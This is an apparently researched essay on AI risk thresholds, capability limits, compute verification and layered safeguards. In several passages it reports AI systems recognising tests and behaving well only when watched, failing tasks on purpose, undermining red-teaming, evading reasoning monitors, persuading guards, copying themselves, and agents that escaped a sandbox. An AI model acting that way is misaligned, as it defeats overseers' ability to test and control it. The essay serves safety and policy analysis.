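*p* = *a*/(*nh*)

With a limit of ten deaths a year, ten developers and a disaster that would kill a million people, the formula gives a threshold of 1 in a million. It treats one disaster with a million deaths as equal to a million separate accidents that each kill one person. Many people would consider the single disaster worse, and for them the threshold should be lower. Regulators of aircraft and reactors likewise demand lower probabilities for worse outcomes.

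As an illustration, Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of biological weapons made with AI, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of control. They allow 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power. They don't give a time period for these limits, although the total risk depends heavily on it. If ten developers each ran a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every three months, the level in Clymer and colleagues' example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 4%. If each ran a risk of 1 in 100,000 every three months, it would be about 0.04%.

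The proposed limits on the risk of human extinction are far lower. Russell suggested 1 in 100 million a year. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 10^-12 per hour is nearly the same, at about 1 in 114 million a year.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes a risk limit for some AI systems but leaves regulators to set the number. It would sort systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of these would need approval from the authorities of every country where people can use it, based on a company's estimate that the risk of major harm is below "authorized levels". A system strong in all three would need formal proof that people can control it, including with a kill switch that nobody can remove.

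The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, compares this with nuclear power, where it says companies must show a yearly meltdown risk below one in a million. But the NRC's guideline for core damage is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more lenient. Regulators who copied the institute's figure would hold AI developers to a stricter standard than the nuclear industry.

### Why the estimates are weak

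To estimate the risk of a disaster, analysts usually break it into steps and estimate each one. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. In 1% of cases the model supplies something crucial that the person lacked, and 1% of those people then succeed. The expected number of attacks is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. But if each of the three numbers could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one attack in 100,000 years to ten attacks a year. An analyst could not tell from this estimate whether the model meets Wasil and colleagues' limit.

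Developers can narrow some of these ranges with experiments, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. Others, such as how many people will try, depend on strangers' intentions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considers the science of testing AI capabilities underdeveloped. Researchers do not yet know how many capabilities grow as models get larger, or how much later training and better tools will add. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the model's weights have not changed.

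Weak estimates can still be useful for comparisons. If the same method puts one model's risk at twenty times another's, the first probably deserves more caution, even if both numbers are wrong. Weak estimates are much less useful for showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, so a regulator that insisted on such a number might receive a guess that only looks precise.

A regulator could instead refuse approval whenever any plausible risk estimate exceeds the threshold. This would protect the public if the true risk is high, but at present it might amount to a ban on frontier models, since few developers could rule out the highest estimates. Deciding how to treat uncertainty therefore carries as much power as setting the threshold.

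### Models that recognise tests

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI systems sometimes recognise test environments, and experts expected more capable systems to get better at it.

Passing an examination is almost no evidence that a model is honest if a deceptive model would usually recognise the examination and behave well. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model always passes their examination, and a deceptive model that does not recognise the examination passes 5% of the time. If a deceptive model would never recognise it, the reviewers should lower their estimate to about 0.6% after a pass. If a deceptive model would recognise it 90% of the time and behave well whenever it did, they should lower their estimate only to about 9%.

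Trustworthiness arguments are the most vulnerable to deception by the model, because they depend directly on observed good behaviour. A model can also undermine an inability argument by failing a task on purpose, although training it on the task makes this harder. Control arguments are less vulnerable because reviewers assume that the model is hostile. But if the red team uses the same model as the attacker, the model might hold back and make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

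Evidence from inside the model could help. Wasil and colleagues propose a blind trial in which developers receive, say, 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they think someone is watching. The developers see only situations in which all the models behave identically, so they must identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings. Success would be good evidence that the method detects the kind of deception the testers planted, but deception that arose by accident during training might look different inside the model.

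### Pachocki's common limits

If nobody can tell whether a more capable model would be safe, developers could agree not to build it yet. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to measure how capable their models have become by how well they predict text they have not seen before.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to a typical *q* of 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

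Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to detect tests more often and today's alignment checks to get worse. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

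The measure has an advantage over behavioural tests because developers take it on the raw model, before further training teaches it to act as an assistant or agent, so there is less reason to fear that the model will hide its ability. A company could still cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman commented on the forum LessWrong that a developer could probably make a model's perplexity worse without losing much of the ability the developer cares about.

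Loss per token is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, they score 0.90 and 0.75, and only the second would break a rule that loss must stay above 0.80. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, and OpenAI's staff replied that such adjustments are easy.

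A more serious problem is that perplexity misses much of what models gain from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although they were almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

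Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that any limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. Lorica reports that Anthropic's concerns included two about developers who reached the limit. They would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to invent better training methods. Capability might then jump as soon as the limit was lifted.

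Low perplexity may still be a good warning sign. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor by reading it. If this pattern holds, a limit on perplexity would restrict the models that most need new monitoring methods, even though perplexity is a poor measure of general ability.

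### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's September plan would use several measures to slow AI progress. He gave two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
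2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. This step matters for any limit, because outsiders cannot otherwise see what a company is training. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. But under the plan, the evaluators only check, report and advise, so somebody else would have to stop a dangerous project.

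In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* laws requiring several measures, including risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

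A wait like this slows developers little at first, but more as AI research speeds up. If a developer needs 90 days to produce each new model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16%. If AI cut those 90 days to 10, the same wait would more than double the cycle. However fast research became, the 14-day wait would limit a developer to 26 cycles a year, and the longer wait that Amodei proposes for the law would limit it to between four and six.

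Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company that is ahead might gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current position. But Anthropic has delayed its own training, which puts it at a disadvantage if rivals do not follow. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that any limits must become a global agreement, and that it is still unclear who would measure and enforce them.

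### Checking a limit through hardware

Limits on computing power are easier to check from outside than limits on ability. The Future of Life Institute would ban any system that takes more than 10^27 operations to train, or that runs at more than 10^20 operations per second, until countries agree to raise the cap. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, about 320,000 such chips would need three months to perform 10^27 operations. A data centre of that size is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and only a few companies make the chips.

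To verify a cap, governments would first need a register of advanced chips, with manufacturers reporting sales and inspectors visiting data centres. They would then have to find out what the chips are doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a record of the weights they are training. The developer would tell inspectors how it trained the model, and the inspectors could repeat short parts of the training to see whether the results match the stored records. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 5% of its chips for a forbidden project, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

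Such checks would miss chips that were never registered. A company could also split a large project among several sites, so inspectors would have to compare records from all of them. Better training methods would weaken the cap over time, as they would the EU's threshold. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that, for this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally, considered perplexity a better basis for limits than computing power alone. But inspectors cannot read perplexity from a chip. They would have to run the model on text they had kept secret, because a developer could otherwise improve its score by training on the test.

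Reinforcement learning and research experiments use the same chips as serving ordinary customers, so a cap on single training runs could miss much of what makes models more capable. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting all the computing that a company uses to improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than let companies relabel capability research. The simplest rule would count all the computing a company does, but it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models.

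### Deciding when to continue

Test recognition matters again when someone has to decide whether to lift a limit. Suppose the limit can be lifted once a monitor reliably catches deceptive models. Developers could test the monitor on models they know to be deceptive and count how many it catches, but a more capable model might hide its intentions in a way that none of those did. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. A limit might then last much longer than its supporters expect, and the pressure to abandon it would grow.

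If each company could judge for itself whether the milestone had been met, the most optimistic one would go first (the unilateralist's curse). Others would probably follow to avoid falling behind. An outside body with the power to refuse would prevent this if its decision bound all the companies. Pachocki seems to accept the need for one. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki, in a September essay, called for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

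## Whether several imperfect safeguards can be enough together

Every safeguard discussed so far can fail, from developers' good intentions to mathematical proof. Someone could accept this and still reject the case for guarantees, because no safeguard has to be perfect if others still work when it fails. Russell and his colleagues criticize good intentions, education, codes, laws and incentives one at a time, but a disaster may require all of them to fail together, which could be extremely rare.

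### Defence in depth

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels of protection for a reactor. Each level after the first takes effect if the previous one fails. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels. The right-hand column of the table lists possible rough counterparts for an AI agent.

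| Purpose of the level | In a reactor | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent faults | Cautious design and careful construction | Training that makes harmful behaviour rare |
| 2. Detect and control faults | Control systems and surveillance | Monitors that flag unusual actions |
| 3. Control accidents that designers foresaw | Emergency cooling and other safety systems | A sandbox that blocks access to the internet |
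| 4. Keep a severe accident from getting worse | Accident management by trained staff | Staff who can shut down every copy of the agent |
| 5. Limit the harm outside | Off-site emergency response | Outside organisations that can restore their systems from backups |

The levels have to be independent, or one event could make several of them fail. The IAEA warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Fifteen years later, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators.

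The same guidance adds that having several levels does not justify running a reactor without one of them. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, after operators had switched off several safety systems. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which left the sandbox as almost the only protection.

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known image of defence in depth in *Human error* (2000), which compares each layer of protection to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, such as an operator's mistake. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into the system, often years before an accident. Time pressure and understaffing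 are latent conditions that can each open holes in several slices at once.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose five safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all five. That cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 100, so the safeguards fail together about a thousand times as often. In general, if *n* safeguards each fail with probability *q*, and a share *β* of those failures has a common cause, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

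*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)^*n*

The table applies this to safeguards that each fail 10% of the time.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Five safeguards | Ten safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 55 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| All | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

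If a common cause defeats all five safeguards even 1% of the time, adding five more of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Having one safeguard that the cause does not affect helps much more. If the cause defeats only four of the five, and the fifth still fails 10% of the time for other reasons, all five fail together about once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100.

Nuclear engineers estimate *β* from long records of failed pumps and valves. Nobody has such records for AI safeguards, so the objection that several of them together will be enough depends on an unknown value of *β*. Safeguards that all operate through the same few companies probably have a larger share of their failures in common than pumps do.

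### Layers inside AI systems

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with the help of more than 100 experts, that present AI safety techniques all have flaws but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. They compare this to the control of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together greatly reduce infections although none of them always works. An AI developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, and monitor how people use it. Suppliers could also restrict the materials needed for a biological attack.

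They also describe a trick that could defeat several of these layers for the same reason. Users can sometimes get a harmful result by breaking a task into small steps that each look innocent, so the model doesn't refuse and the filters don't block anything. The trick wouldn't affect a laboratory supplier's customer checks, because the attacker still has to order the materials.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses more systematically. They examined which of seven conditions might make each of seven alignment methods fail. The conditions included a sudden jump in capability and a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. The three methods that fit most easily into today's training share nearly all their weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, AI systems rate them; and in the third, a weaker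 supervisor trains a stronger model.

Other combinations look better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It could miss early deception, but it avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on using the two together. They call their ratings exploratory, since these are theoretical judgements. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

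### What could defeat the social safeguards together

Four pressures could each weaken several social safeguards at the same time. The table gives a rough judgement of which ones would suffer most.

| Shared cause | Safeguards it weakens most | What would largely survive |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Good intentions, codes that companies may relax if rivals do, voluntary delays | Laws that bind all the rivals, damages already owed |
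| Mistaken confidence in the same tests | Good intentions, safety frameworks, approval before release, insurance premiums | Strict liability, physical limits on what a system can reach |
| Dependence on developers' information | Regulators, outside auditors, insurers, public education | Conscientious staff, evaluators with their own access |
| Political influence | Legislation, enforcement, codes that rely on a threat of regulation | Other countries' laws, most private lawsuits, staff who refuse to take part |

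Mistaken confidence in tests may be the most dangerous of the four because nobody would notice it. One reassuring test result can lead executives to release a model, keep the model below the threshold in a safety framework, satisfy an auditor and lower an insurance premium. These safeguards all depend on the same measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so that measurement could be wrong for every developer at once.

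Industry codes appear most exposed because all four pressures can weaken them. Companies write the codes while competing with each other, base them on their own tests, decide what to publish, and face penalties only if a government imposes them. Legislation withstands competition better than the other social safeguards, but only where it applies, and it is most vulnerable to political influence. In the United States, the administration that obtained a voluntary accord without penalties also told agencies to challenge state AI laws.

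None of the four pressures defeats every safeguard. Staff who know that a test is misleading can warn a regulator, and a foreign government can enforce its law when another government will not. Whistleblower protection is valuable even though few people ever use it, because it still works when the official channels for information have failed.

These channels can fail too if they rely on the same people. An employee who could warn the public may hold shares that would lose value if they did, and an independent evaluator may need the developer's permission to return. To estimate how independent two safeguards are, one would have to ask who pays for each, who can stop it and whose information it uses, because counting them gives a much poorer estimate.

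### Resilience

A different defence of imperfect safeguards relies on measures outside the AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from shocks that nobody can predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences should lie outside the model, and give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model that writes a persuasive message has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and trained employees can still stop the fraud, whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against biological weapons by controlling dangerous materials and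 equipment.

They divide resilience measures into four groups:

1. Protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the knowledge and institutions that other defences need, for example by funding research and hiring experts in government.
3. Preparing for particular dangers with early warning systems, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Spreading AI widely through competition and openly released models, and dividing oversight among several regulators.

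The first three groups should help however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they cautiously recommend it for now. They reject the opposite policy of restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because it creates single points of failure. If thousands of products use the same model, one flaw in it affects them all, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

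This argument about common causes of failure is strong, and it also counts against some proposals for guarantees. But openly released models have a common cause of failure too, because anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can take back the copies. Diversity among models protects users against a shared flaw but does not protect a victim against an attacker who needs only one suitable model.

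Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly misaligned system would get the chance to cause a catastrophe. They imagine a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible, and expect its owners to shut it down and redesign it at once. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at lesser tasks.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested this expectation. After OpenAI's agents took over a software store, the company repaired it and resumed testing, and the agents soon got out again. This does not refute the general argument, because it happened during testing rather than ordinary use and society absorbed the damage fairly easily. But it suggests that a developer in a hurry may respond to an early warning with only a patch.

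Bengio and colleagues found little research on whether resilience measures work against AI harms. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have an advantage over defenders in biology, and that AI may increase that advantage. Funding is also limited. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. OpenAI's foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, including AI resilience.

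Recovery measures can also share causes of failure. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

The most basic limit of resilience is that people must survive to recover. Bloomfield and Rushby value resilience for new technologies where people can learn from failures, but think it does not directly apply where the harm would be existential or irreversible. They would still use its methods to detect near misses, so that people could impose stricter controls before a system became too dangerous. In more limited disasters, resilience can reduce the number of deaths and the chance that one failure leads to another.

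### Systems that look for the holes

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. An attacker actively looks for a way through the safeguards. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through all of them. If 1,200 agents each made ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 11%.

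A reliable alarm can help more than another layer. If every failed attempt had a 10% chance of making staff stop all the agents, the agents would get only about ten attempts on average, and their chance of success would drop to around 1 in 10,000. But people have to act on the alarm, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after their own alarm in June.

Pessimists think that no set of safeguards would contain a system much more capable than its overseers. Such a system could find weaknesses its overseers had never imagined, persuade them to lift a restriction, or behave well until it no longer needed to. Dung and Mai illustrate part of this worry with AI debate, where humans judging an argument between superintelligent systems might be like gorillas judging a debate between humans. A large enough gap in ability would then make every safeguard that depends on human judgement fail together.

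Tao is more hopeful about physical safeguards. An AI system is software running on chips that need electricity, so in principle someone can always cut the power by hand, provided that no computer controls the switch. But the system may be able to persuade the person guarding the switch to leave it on. Tao accepts that persuasive systems and the large number of users would make complete control very hard to enforce. Cutting the power also works only if the system has not already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

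The disagreement therefore depends heavily on timing. Several layers of safeguards may contain a system that is somewhat better than people at a few tasks, and overseers will learn from its failed attempts to get past them. If capability rises faster than overseers can fix the weaknesses, the same layers could go from adequate to useless without much warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can also use AI and examine a model's internal workings. The pessimists expect people to have less time and doubt that the defenders' AI would be trustworthy.

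### Whether a guarantee stands apart

Supporters of guarantees may reply that these worries show why layers cannot replace proof. The IAEA's guidance partly supports them. Independent levels of protection are not possible for some failures, such as the sudden rupture of the vessel around a reactor's core. In those cases the IAEA calls for better materials, regular inspections and extra safety margins, so engineers require more assurance that the vessel itself will hold. An AI system that could cause irreversible harm as soon as it escaped would be a similar case.

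Even a flawless safety proof depends on people to write a specification that rules out the harm, check that the proof's assumptions describe the real world, and require developers to use the result. Layered safeguards fail only if every layer fails, but all three of these steps must succeed. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed 0.9^3, or about 73%, of the time, and the proof would fail to protect people the other 27%.

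The same four pressures can break the links. Competition encourages companies to ask for a lenient specification. Officials may have to take a developer's word about how a system will connect to the outside world. Political influence can block the law that would make the guarantee compulsory. Doubt about timely adoption was one reason the Safeguarded AI programme changed course. If every developer relied on the same world model, one error in it would undermine all their proofs, just as one misleading test can undermine several social safeguards.

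A guarantee still requires people to make good decisions, but it improves the conditions for making them, because people make more of them in advance and in public. Outsiders can study a published specification for months, and anyone can run the program that checks the proof. Once hardware enforces the check, an executive with a deadline can't quietly waive it the way they could waive a monitoring rule. The proof also doesn't depend on a model behaving honestly in tests.

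Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that a common cause makes five social safeguards fail together 1 time in 100, and that they are backed by a guarantee that fails 27% of the time. If the common cause does not affect the guarantee, everything fails together about 1 time in 370. If it also stops governments from requiring the guarantee, everything still fails together 1 time in 100. A guarantee is therefore most valuable when its adoption does not depend on whatever has weakened the other safeguards.

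### When one developer declines

A thought experiment separates the technical problem from the social one. Suppose someone finds a perfect proof of safety, with the right specification and true assumptions, but using it raises a developer's costs by 30%. There are five equally large developers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster without the proof. If none of them uses it, the yearly risk is about 4.9%. If all five do, the risk is zero. If four adopt it and the fifth declines, the yearly risk is still 1%.

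At first the risk falls to 1%. But the fifth developer's costs are now 23% lower than its rivals', so it can charge less or train larger models. If it won all the customers, and the risk grew in proportion to use, the risk would return to about 5%. The other four would probably expect this, and some might drop the proof to stay in business, even if every developer sincerely preferred a world in which all five used it.

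The other safeguards then have to do the work. Suppose each developer would spend $20 billion a year without the proof, which therefore costs $6 billion:

- Good intentions and education could make the fifth developer's staff object, but an executive might overrule or replace them.
- A voluntary code has no hold on a company that refuses to sign it.
- Liability would give the company a reason to spend up to $5 billion, if it could lose $500 billion in a disaster. That falls $1 billion short.
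- A fine would have to exceed $6 billion if officials always caught the company, or $12 billion if they caught it half the time. The maximum under the EU's AI Act would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion.

Banning the sale of unproven systems would be more effective than a fine because the company would lose its customers. It would work only if every large market joined and officials could detect a system the company kept for its own use. The ban would also fail if the fifth developer published its model for anyone to download or was in a country that refused to take part.

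The remaining option is to protect the things that a dangerous system would need. A DNA synthesiser that makes only permitted sequences would block a dangerous one, whichever developer's model designed it. Governments could require a proof for the synthesiser without the fifth developer's consent, but they would need the consent of the countries where companies make and use synthesisers, and one of those could decline too.
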